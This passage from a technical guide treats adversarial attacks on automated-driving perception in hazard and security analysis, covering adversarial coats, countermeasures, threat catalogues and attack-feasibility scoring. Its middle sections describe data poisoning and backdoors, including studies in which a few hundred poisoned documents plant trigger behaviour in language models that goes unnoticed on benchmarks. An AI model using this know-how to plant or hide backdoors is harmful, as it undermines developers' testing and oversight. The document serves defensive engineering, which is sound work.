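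A coat patterned to hide its wearer from a pedestrian detector will go untested if neither the safety team nor the security team takes responsibility for it. Borg and colleagues left security out of SMIRK's safety case because SOTIF excludes antagonistic attacks, which was a reasonable limit for a research system in a simulator. A carmaker could make the same exclusion while its security team examined only wireless connections, updates and diagnostic sockets. Both analyses would be complete by their own rules. The first evidence of the problem might be a collision, which the carmaker's monitoring could record as an ordinary missed pedestrian.

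### Entering adversarial triggers in a hazard analysis

Engineers already search for natural triggers. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, did so for a collision avoidance function on their own test platform. Adversarial triggers can go into the same list, in five steps:

1. Start from the hazardous behaviour and work back to the wrong outputs that could cause it, such as a missing detection, a false one or a wrong distance.
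2. For each wrong output, list natural and crafted triggers together, grouped by the weakness they expose.
3. Mark every trigger that a person could place at will, and pass it to the security team for a feasibility rating.
4. Test the triggers, and record how far along the chain each failure went.
5. Choose countermeasures, note which link each one breaks, and repeat the tests with the countermeasures in place.

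For the example car, the list might begin like this:

| Triggering condition | Weakness | Wrong output | Behaviour of the car | Can someone place it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun behind a pedestrian | Camera's limited brightness range | No pedestrian | Does not brake | No |
| Heavy rain | Brittleness | Detection comes and goes | Brakes late | No |
| Patterned coat from a shop | Few similar coats in the training data | No pedestrian | Does not brake | Yes |
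| Coat with a pattern designed to hide the wearer | Brittleness | No pedestrian | Does not brake | Yes |
| Life-sized photograph on a metal board | Network cannot tell a picture from a person | False pedestrian | Brakes for nobody | Yes |

The shop coat gets a "yes" because an attacker who discovers its effect can simply buy one.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that identified triggers can serve as test scenarios. For a crafted trigger, useful evidence includes robust accuracy over a permitted set of perturbations that matches the trigger, followed by physical tests at the distances, speeds and lighting in which the car will operate. Each test needs an unaltered control, such as the same person in a plain coat. The record should state whether the network missed the person in a few images or throughout the approach, whether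 the controller sent a braking command, and whether the car stopped.

To claim with 95% confidence that a pattern succeeds less than 5% of the time, engineers need 59 independent runs without a success. The claim covers only that pattern under the tested conditions, not other patterns an attacker might design.

### Countermeasures and the links they break

A second sensor can stop the network's wrong output from determining the car's behaviour. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, automatic emergency braking prevented every accident caused by the false distance when it had its own independent data, but only 19.17% when it relied on the same corrupted data as the rest of the system. The perfect result is partly due to the assumption that the attack could not reach the independent source. Yan and Yin, however, describe an attack that deceives cameras and lidar, a laser-based distance sensor,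 at the same time.

The example car's radar would protect against missed pedestrians only if it could trigger some braking without confirmation from the camera. The car would then also brake for traffic cones, so the engineers might limit this to light braking or to objects very close ahead.

**A plausibility check** can stop a wrong output or command before the car acts on it. Chen and colleagues included one that blocks commands outside a permitted range of acceleration and braking. The check and a simulated driver together prevented 45% of the accidents caused by false distances, while the driver alone prevented 40%. Such a check could not detect a missed pedestrian, because continuing without braking is an ordinary command. A more useful check for the example car would raise an alarm when the radar tracks an object in the car's path for a second or more and the camera network detects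 nothing there. None of these studies measured how well that would work.

**Robust training** reduces the weakness itself. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly search for the most damaging change within the permitted set and train the network to answer correctly despite it. Yan and Yin call it the most effective defence based on experiment rather than proof, but report that accuracy under attack remains far below accuracy on clean images in large collections, including one of street scenes. They also report that experiment-based defences may fail against attacks they were not built for. Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. Its benefit for a whole car is unknown, since neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared networks with and without it.

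**Certified bounds** guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer, which breaks the link between the trigger and the wrong output for those changes. One method, randomised smoothing, has the network classify many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If σ is the strength of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer and p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

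R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Since engineers estimate the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is about 0.64. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 7,500 values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a change of about 43, nearly seventy times the certified limit. The certificate protects against faint changes across the image, but not against the change to the coat. Yan and Yin add that exact verification methods need too much computation for large networks.

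The driver may still prevent the harm after everything else has failed. In simulation, the driver alone prevented 40% of the accidents caused by false distances with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, and 53.33% with a reaction time of one second. These numbers are rough because the simulated driver followed fixed rules, but they give engineers a reason to re-examine a C1 rating that assumes the driver can simply brake.

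Countermeasures can also interfere with each other. When Chen and colleagues falsified both the distance and the steering, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but adding the command check and independent emergency braking lowered this to 51.67%. They attribute the drop mainly to the emergency braking, which overrode the driver's actions when the car was leaving its lane. Similarly, a learned back-up controller prevented nearly all the forward collisions that false distances caused, but in 65.83% of the runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. The tests in step 5 therefore need to cover the countermeasures in combination as well as one at a time.

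## Poisoned training data and backdoors as faults introduced during development

An attacker who prints a pattern on a coat can exploit only the weaknesses that training left in the camera network, but one who can reach the training data can create a new weakness and choose what triggers it. The example car then leaves the factory with the fault already in the network's weights. Safety engineers have long dealt with faults introduced during development, and several of their controls also apply to poisoned data. Testing loses the most value, because an attacker can design the fault to pass the tests.

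### Why a backdoor is a systematic fault

Suppose an employee at a labelling company deletes the pedestrian labels from training images where a pedestrian stands beside a particular yellow sign. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, so the network learns to detect pedestrians except when they are next to that sign. In Khlaaf's terms, the error is the false label, the fault is the resulting weights, and the failure occurs years later, when a car using the network does not detect a pedestrian beside such a sign.

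A backdoor has all the properties of a systematic fault. It enters during development, and the factory copies it into every car with the weights. The failure recurs whenever the camera records a scene that meets the trigger condition, and only new weights remove the fault.

### How a backdoor differs from an ordinary mistake

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the condition that triggers it and wants the system to pass its tests. Passed tests are therefore weaker evidence against a backdoor than against an ordinary design mistake. Nobody chooses the condition under which an ordinary mistake appears, so testers who try enough different situations have a fair chance of finding it, and each passed test gives them some reason for confidence.

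Other safety arguments weaken for the same reason. If the network misses wheelchair users because the training images contained too few of them, engineers can add more, but adding ordinary images does not reliably dilute a backdoor. Engineers sometimes use two networks from separate teams, expecting them to make different mistakes, but if both teams bought the same labelled images, both networks may have the same backdoor.

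In the joint analysis, the hazard is still that the car does not brake for a pedestrian. The safety team can list a fault in the weights as a cause, and the security team can add the training images and labels to the assets in the TARA. The security team should tell the safety team which tests an attacker could have anticipated. Otherwise, the safety team may count those tests as evidence that the fault is absent.

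### What an ordinary test set can reveal

Let p be the share of ordinary scenes that contain the trigger, and N the number of independent scenes in the test set. The probability that the test set contains the trigger at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) used a realistic number of video clips, 6,019, to validate a driving model. If one scene in a million contains the yellow sign next to a pedestrian, the chance that 6,019 scenes include one is about 0.6%. For a 95% chance, the engineers would need roughly 3/p scenes, where p is the frequency of such scenes, or three million in this case. Clips from the same drive resemble each other, so they cover less than the formula assumes.

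Including the trigger is not enough, because engineers usually judge a network by its average. If m is the ordinary miss rate and s the miss rate when the trigger is present, the test shows

observed miss rate = (1 − p) · m + p · s

Suppose the trigger is much more common, appearing in one scene in a thousand, with m = 7% and s = 92.5%. The observed miss rate is then 7.09%. With 6,019 scenes, chance alone moves the result by about 0.33 percentage points, so nobody would notice the 0.09-point increase. The test set would contain about six triggered scenes, and their failures would be mixed in with about 420 ordinary misses. An engineer who looked through all the misses might see the same sign in several of them, but if the trigger appeared in only one scene in a million, there would be no such pattern to find.

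Attackers can make the condition even rarer. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that need both a trigger and another circumstance, such as a sticker that works only on red cars. If one car in ten thousand has the sticker and one in ten is red, one in a hundred thousand meets both conditions.

### Poisoning experiments on language models

Early backdoor experiments, such as BadNets, used image classifiers. Later work on language models often measured attacks by the percentage of training data they needed. This suggested that large datasets offered some protection, since even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

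Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more clean text, about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

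The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged, and by the end of training the increases exceeded 200.

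They found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models, that is, trained them further on a smaller dataset. One backdoor made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German after a trigger. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. The formula they fitted to these results is

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For any given success rate, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five to the β that the attacker needs. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact form matters less than the weak dependence on n.

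Standard benchmarks did not reveal a language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which scored within 0.01 of the clean model on all eight benchmarks compared. However, the study tested only simple behaviours in models that are small by current standards, and it did not show a pretraining backdoor surviving the kind of safety training that commercial models receive.

Poisoning can also work without a secret trigger, by making a model wrong about a subject. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, which *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises, Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a language model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks, which measured something else, did not change. A tester could find this fault by asking enough medical questions of the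 kind patients and doctors ask every day.

### Poisoning experiments on driving models

Shuai and colleagues attacked a model that predicts what a car's front camera will see next. A separate module uses the prediction to plan the car's path. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames of eight-frame clips and left the last four unchanged, with no rider. The model learned to predict that a road with this rider would soon be empty. They did not alter any labels or the planning module's training data.

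They then showed the model new clips with the rider in all four opening frames:

| Poisoned share of training clips | Rider missing from the whole prediction | Planned path continues when it should yield | Both in the same clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

On clips without the rider, the model poisoned at 5% scored slightly better than the clean one in both the quality of its predicted images and the accuracy of its planned path. A developer who picked the model with the best validation scores would have picked a poisoned one.

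The poisoned model also erased similar objects, including a rider in blue in 34.2% of clips and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%. Shuai and colleagues take these lower rates as a sign that the trigger is specific, but failures this frequent could also alert a tester to a problem. However, the clean model erased the yellow rider in 18.8% of clips, and there is no clean figure for the blue rider or the bicycle, so it is unknown how many of these failures the backdoor caused. The experiment covered one model and one trigger, and no vehicle, real or simulated, drove the planned paths.

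Zhang and colleagues attacked networks that assign a category to every pixel of a road scene. The attacker, who does not know the victim's network, trains a substitute to choose the trigger's shape, size and position, then changes the pixel labels in a small part of the training data. On one dataset of driving images, the attack made one network label cars with the trigger as "road" with a success rate of 94%. That network's score on clean images fell only from 0.632 to 0.631.

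The evidence on perception is more mixed than the headline success rates suggest. The attack's success rate was 75% when the researchers tried to turn pedestrians into road and 41% for riders. In another network, a backdoor that made empty road look like a car lowered the clean score from 0.589 to 0.498, a drop that an engineer should notice by comparing the network with an earlier version.

It is also unclear whether a near-constant number of poisoned images would be enough to backdoor a camera network regardless of the size of its training set. Shuai and colleagues used the same 28,130 training clips throughout, so their results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned clips from that of their share. A carmaker that relies on the size of its dataset for protection assumes that a larger dataset takes more poisoned samples to backdoor. That assumption failed for language models,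 and these driving experiments did not test it.

### From the camera car to the software update

A poisoned sample can enter at several stages, and each allows different checks. Suppose the picture with the yellow sign begins as a recording from a camera car. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists ways to tamper with such data, including intercepting it on its way to the developer. If the camera car signs each file at recording, the developer can detect later changes. The signature does not help if the attacker stages the scene, since placing a yellow sign beside real pedestrians produces a genuine recording. According to the same paper, an attacker can also keep the poisoned data statistically close to the rest, so a search for unusual images may find nothing.

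The staged picture is harmless until someone labels it falsely, and a second person labeling it independently would mark the pedestrian that the false label omits. If the attacker has altered 250 labels and the company checks 1% of its images this way, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one. It would probably find two or three, though, and treat them as ordinary carelessness. To recognize the attack, checkers would have to look for what the mislabeled pictures have in common. Label checks would miss the attack by Shuai and colleagues, whose training targets were genuine recordings. A check for objects that vanish between one frame and the next might catch it.

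Many developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained on more public data than people could read or view. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a common pretraining dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share of the largest model's training data that their 250 poisoned documents made up. Developers can filter such data automatically and keep an exact copy of the data they used, so that they can search it when someone reports an attack.

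Fine-tuning data is often small enough for people to inspect every example. It may come from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues consider these contractors a possible route for an attacker, but note that researchers have studied this route less.

A developer who downloads a finished model may have no training data to inspect. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* attributes the sharing of models partly to the cost of training them. An attacker may also not need to poison any data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts in a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights, and checked the result with a set of 1,025 such facts. The model performed about as well as before on other medical tasks. A developer can check the downloaded file against the publisher's checksum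 to confirm that nobody changed it in transit, but this doesn't reveal what the publisher put in it. Developers may also be slow to learn of a problem. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, found that some model-sharing sites lack effective ways to track faults and pass on corrections.

An update after sale repeats the whole process with new data. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes cars that receive continuous updates and run software from several outside companies. The signature check that stops a forged update would accept a poisoned one, because the carmaker would have signed it without knowing it was poisoned. Engineers can run the old and new networks on the same recordings and examine every scene where their outputs differ, but this would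 reveal a backdoor only if a recording contains the trigger.

### Controls for systematic faults and the evidence for them

Data provenance is a record of where each sample came from and who changed it. It can expose tampering and help engineers trace other samples from the same source after they find a poisoned one. But the record has to be nearly complete. If a company can trace 99.9% of a million images, the remaining thousand are still four times the 250 documents that were enough in the language model experiments.

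Carmakers already assess whether a supplier can develop parts to the required ASIL. For a labelling company, the assessment should also cover whether one employee can change labels alone, and whether the company keeps a record of changes that the employee cannot erase. An ordinary quality audit might pass a company that employs someone working for an attacker, as long as that person follows the procedure. None of the experiments above tested provenance records or supplier audits, so the argument for them is based only on how the attacks work.

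Tool qualification needs a different change. ISO 26262 has engineers consider whether a software tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch it. If later checks are likely to catch the error, the tool needs less scrutiny. A training script or labelling tool may therefore receive little scrutiny, because engineers test the finished network thoroughly. However, they should not assume that tests on ordinary traffic are likely to detect a deliberate backdoor, for the reasons given in the test-set calculation.

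Independent retraining can remove a backdoor if the new data does not come from the poisoned source. Engineers can also train a second network from scratch on separately collected and labelled images and compare it with the first. The two networks should disagree when the yellow sign is present, so the comparison requires images that include the sign. Retraining the networks in cars already on the road raises separate certification questions.

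Continuing to train the same model on clean data is cheaper, and its effect has been measured. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 further clean examples reduced the success rate to almost zero. Further pretraining on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly. About 100 corrective examples, consisting of German questions with English answers, brought the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, but the researchers knew what the backdoor did, which a carmaker usually would not. They also cite earlier work in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models.

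The remaining control is to search for the trigger directly. Some methods look for anomalies in the input, others try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, and others compare a suspect model's internals with those of models known to be clean. Zhang and colleagues tested six defences against their attacks and report that none mitigated them reliably. Testing variations on ordinary scenes may help when a backdoor also affects similar objects, as the blue rider suggests, but this effect can fade. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, a language model at first also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon removed most of these reactions, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly.

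Engineers can measure how well their search for backdoors works by having a separate team plant some in copies of the network without revealing the triggers. If the searchers find only 12 of 20, then finding none in the original network is weak evidence that it has none. Finding all 20 would show only that the search works on backdoors like the planted ones.

A check outside the model can limit the harm even if no one knows the trigger. Alber and colleagues compared their medical model's answers with a structured database of medical knowledge, which caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Of the answers it flagged, 81.3% were harmful. Beside the yellow sign, the example car's radar could provide a comparable check if the controller let the radar trigger some braking on its own.

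## Listing attacks from threat catalogues and rating their feasibility

A team that lists attacks from memory will find only those its members have read about, such as the patterned coat or the mislabelled yellow sign. Public catalogues of attacks on AI systems give it a longer list to start from. These catalogues cover learned components of every kind, so they leave out details of particular systems, such as brakes or pedestrians. The team still has to decide which attacks could reach its own system, which hazard each could cause and how easily someone could carry it out.

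### What the catalogues contain

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both group attack techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the May 2026 release had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, also counts 35 mitigations. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The two that are specific to AI are gaining access to a model and staging an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on.

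Each technique has an identifier, a name, a tactic and a description. In a copy of the data from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, entry AML.T0001 falls under the reconnaissance tactic, which is gathering information about a target. It describes an attacker who reads academic papers about attacks on the target's class of model and looks for existing code. A copy from MISP, a platform for sharing threat information, includes entry AML.T0008.003, which covers physical objects that attackers buy or make. Its examples include stickers and T-shirts with adversarial patterns, and laser pointers that disrupt a sensor, so the coat fits this entry.

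Techniques also have a maturity level, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as having worked in research, "demonstrated" as having worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" as having been used by an attacker in a real incident. The word "feasible" can mislead a car maker's team, because it is the lowest maturity level in ATLAS, while a TARA gives high attack feasibility to easy attacks. A technique at the lowest maturity level can still be easy to carry out.

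The MITRE ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. An analysis should therefore record which release the team used.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that is closer to a textbook than a database. The March 2025 edition separates predictive systems, such as the camera network, from generative ones, such as language models. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. For predictive systems, the main classes are evasion (adversarial examples), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative systems, they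 include supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy defines each class, cites research on it and discusses mitigations.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes shorter lists for developers. Its 2025 list for language model applications has ten entries, starting with prompt injection and including data and model poisoning and "excessive agency" (giving a model more permissions than its task needs). A separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025, covers problems such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Each entry describes a weakness, gives example attack scenarios and suggests ways to prevent it. Little in either list applies to the camera network.

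CyberDefenders recommends ATLAS for techniques and cases, and NIST and OWASP for vocabulary and risk framing. This division also suits hazard analysis, because the team needs specific techniques to ask about and can use NIST's classes to check whether it has missed a whole kind of attack.

### From a catalogue entry to a cause of a hazard

The team first removes techniques that do not fit the system. For example, prompt injection does not apply to a car whose only learned component is the camera network. The team should write down that reason, because adding a voice assistant would make prompt injection relevant again.

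Filtering by access needs more care. Attacks that require the network's weights should stay on the list, even if the weights are secret, until someone has tested the protection that stops people from reading the chip's memory in the production car. Anyone can buy the car and take it apart. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reports that equipment for voltage glitching, which disturbs a chip's power supply so that it skips a security check, costs from tens of US dollars, and that such faults can defeat the memory protection.

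Next, the team assigns each remaining technique to a component or a data flow. Evasion affects the images going from the camera to the network, poisoning affects the images going into training, and model theft affects the weights in the car's memory. The same technique may appear in several places. For example, an attacker could forge a pedestrian by showing the camera a photograph or by sending a false message from the network to the controller.

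The engineers then trace the attack's effect through the system to see which hazard it could cause. In the example car, a forged pedestrian causes ghost braking only if the radar also detects an object.

The team should also record techniques that lead to no hazard, and give the reason, so that a later reviewer can tell that they were considered and not overlooked. Stealing the weights does not affect the brakes, but it gives the thief a copy on which to design a pattern. CyberDefenders describes a 2020 case in which Microsoft's own red team similarly worked from a copy. The team queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The entry for stolen weights should therefore refer to the entries for the evasion attacks that the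 theft makes easier.

### A security-informed HAZOP of a research vehicle

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) gives the team a systematic way to ask these questions. The team goes through the connections in a design one at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "other than", "early" and "late" to the data passing through each one. Each combination suggests a deviation, such as "no image" or "late image". For each deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and records any action needed. A HARA also uses guide words, but applies them to functions of the whole vehicle.

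Bloomfield and colleagues applied this method to the vehicle in TIGARS, a research project on assuring autonomous road vehicles. They brought together safety and security specialists and included malicious acts among the possible causes. They focused on three interfaces around object detection and sensor fusion because these involved learned components.

One of the resulting hazards was stopping too often. The vehicle makes an emergency stop whenever its advanced cruise control fails, so a recurring fault, or an attacker exploiting this safety mechanism, would make it stop repeatedly in traffic. The study also found that false data sent to the planner, a non-learned component that sets the target speed, could drive the vehicle into obstacles its lidar had already detected. A team that looked only at the AI-specific tactics in ATLAS could easily have missed this. Bloomfield and colleagues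 caution that a more mature vehicle might have given different results, since theirs was partly a research platform.

Applied to the example car, a HAZOP with attacks from the catalogues might include these lines:

| Data flow | Guide word | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image to network | No | Loose connector | Strong light aimed at the lens | Missed pedestrian |
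| Camera image to network | Other than | Low sun changes a person's outline | Coat with an adversarial pattern | Missed pedestrian |
| Network output to controller | Late | Overloaded processor | Attack that delays the network's computation | Late braking |
| Labelled images to training | Less | Too few wheelchair users | Labels deleted beside a yellow sign | Missed pedestrian |
| Weights in the car's memory | Other than | Memory fault changes some values | Forged update | Missed pedestrian or ghost braking |
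| Weights in the car's memory | As well as (someone else also receives them) | None found | Theft through a debug port | None alone; helps someone design the coat |

The team uses the guide words to ask about deviations that no catalogue lists, and the catalogues to find deliberate causes it might miss with the guide words alone. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the analysis periodically and whenever someone updates a safety-related component or new threat information appears.

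### Limits of the catalogues

A catalogue contains only known techniques, and it can miss some of those. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats to machine learning, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from academic papers. They report that several threats are missing from ATLAS, including attacks that steal commercial language models through their public interfaces. They used a language model to extract attack descriptions from more than 300 papers, so the exact count may be off, but the gap is large enough that searching recent papers is worth the time.

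An entry also does not give a likelihood. The label "realized" means only that someone has used the technique in at least one incident. The case studies do not measure frequency either. The Microsoft case was a planned exercise with no criminals involved, although CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research finding that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. Foundjem and colleagues examined 854 machine-learning software repositories and found that the most frequent vulnerabilities were denial of service, improper input checking and buffer overflows, all familiar from ordinary software. In a car, the weak point might be the library that decodes the camera images rather than the neural network that processes them. Breier and Hou found a similar pattern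 in ten published attacks on automotive components. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic computation. These were research demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals use these methods.

The catalogues also cover little beyond the model, and many tests have the same limit. In red teaming, a group takes the attacker's role and looks for flaws. Majumdar and colleagues argue that current AI red teaming concentrates on individual models and neglects how they behave within larger systems and among people. They propose that red teams continue testing models but also examine the whole system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the design stage, for instance, a red team would ask how components might interact unexpectedly and how someone might corrupt the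 data flowing between them.

Suppose a red team tests only the camera network and reports that a pattern hides pedestrians in 40% of images. The engineers still don't know whether the network recovers in time to brake, whether the driver gets a warning, or why the controller ignores a clear radar signal. A test of the whole car might show that the easiest fix is to change the controller. Model tests are still necessary, because engineers can run the network on millions of images but can drive a car at a dummy only a limited number of times. Majumdar and colleagues base their case on argument and on experience in cybersecurity, and they did not run an experiment comparing model tests with whole-system tests.

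### Attack potential in ISO/SAE 21434

With the causes listed, the security team rates how easily someone could carry each one out. ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the method open and gives three examples in an annex. The most detailed, the attack-potential approach, adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
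| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

More points mean a harder attack and therefore lower feasibility. A total of 0 to 13 gives a high feasibility rating, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

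The point values need checking because older versions of the scale are still in circulation. EVITA, an earlier European project on vehicle security, gave 10 points to an attack that takes up to six months, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023). Breier and Hou list the 2021 standard's value for the same attack as 17.

The jump from 4 to 17 points at one month makes the rating very sensitive to small differences in estimated duration. If the other four factors add up to 8, an attack that takes four weeks scores 12 and is rated high, while one that takes five weeks scores 25 and is rated very low. With EVITA's 10 points, the five-week attack would score 18, which is medium. Few analysts could estimate the duration of an untried attack to within a week.

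### Scoring the patterned coat twice

We can now rate the feasibility of using a coat to hide its wearer from the example car's camera. The values below are illustrative judgments, and another team might choose differently. The first attacker is a specialist who starts from scratch, buys a car, studies the camera network's responses and designs a pattern. The second downloads a published tool or pattern and prints it.

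| Factor | Specialist from scratch | Follower with published tools |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 28 | 5 |
| Attack feasibility | Very low | High |

The window of opportunity is easy for both attackers because they can test the pattern on their own car and then use it in any street. Both get 0 for knowledge because neither needs confidential documents. Their ratings are at opposite ends of the scale although the coat, the car and the hazard are the same. Elapsed time accounts for 16 of the 23 points of difference.

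Breier and Hou found the same effect for physical attacks on car electronics. They scored an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts the check on a software update at 27 for the first attacker and 11 for a follower with unlimited access. They recommend rating the follower, because cars stay in service for well over a decade, during which published methods and extracted secrets become available. The rule has an exception for attacks that need new research on each car. The exception doesn't cover a pattern, because every car of the model has the same network, and a pattern that fools one has a good chance of fooling the others.

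They add that a company should not lower an attack's feasibility rating on the grounds that the system resists it until there is evidence of that resistance. For the coat, the team would start from the follower's score of 5. If tests showed that published patterns fail on this network and that a follower would need months of further work, the elapsed time score would rise to 17 and the total to 21, which is a low feasibility rating. The team would then cite the test results in the rating. The rating should be reviewed when someone publishes a new attack on the same kind of network, and the security team can look for one in each monthly ATLAS release.

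The team can also compare attacks before it spends money on tests. In Breier and Hou's terms, one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. A dominated path cannot raise the risk while the easier path exists, so engineers should deal with the easier one first. Shining a strong light into the lens takes less skill than designing a pattern for a coat, but a monitor could notice the glare and warn the driver, while the coat leaves a normal picture. If the car has such a monitor, the light cannot cause the same damage and does not dominate the coat, so the team has to assess both attacks.

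### Why the scores are unstable for learned components

The follower's score depends on transfer, which means that a published pattern also works on a network it was not designed for. In the road-sign experiments, transfer was common among academic networks but rare on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested. Analysts who expect transfer will rate the coat's feasibility as high, and those who don't may rate it as low or very low. Only a test on the car's own network can show who is right, and retraining that network can change the result.

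In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) rated 35 published attacks on camera systems using criteria from the ISO standard, and their ratings show how much the attacker's assumed knowledge matters. Of the 14 attacks on the physical scene, five had a high risk. All five used light, from sources such as projectors, lasers or lamps, and none required knowledge of the system's internals. Six had a low risk, and five of these used printed images, displays or specially made objects. Most of the six required detailed knowledge of the network, and several needed specialised equipment or expert skill. If such an attack can be developed on a public network and transferred to the target, the attacker no longer needs that detailed knowledge, which removes much of the basis for the low rating.

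Kühr and colleagues also interpreted the factors in their own way, treating the window of opportunity as the distance between attacker and victim and leaving elapsed time out of their criteria. EVITA defines the window by access time and the number of targets an attacker has to reach, while Breier and Hou derive it from who the attacker is, such as an owner, a workshop or a stranger. Breier and Hou cite industry critics who found that analysts understand this factor very differently. They also cite a study of machine-learning models in automated driving by Schröder and Breier, who concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort. Recording the five factor values next to the rating at least lets others see where they disagree.

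When someone releases a working attack tool, later attackers can skip most of the research. On the day of publication, the points for elapsed time can fall by 16 and those for expertise by three. The ATLAS entry on reconnaissance describes attackers searching for existing code of this kind. Feasibility ratings therefore need a date, since a new release can make them outdated.

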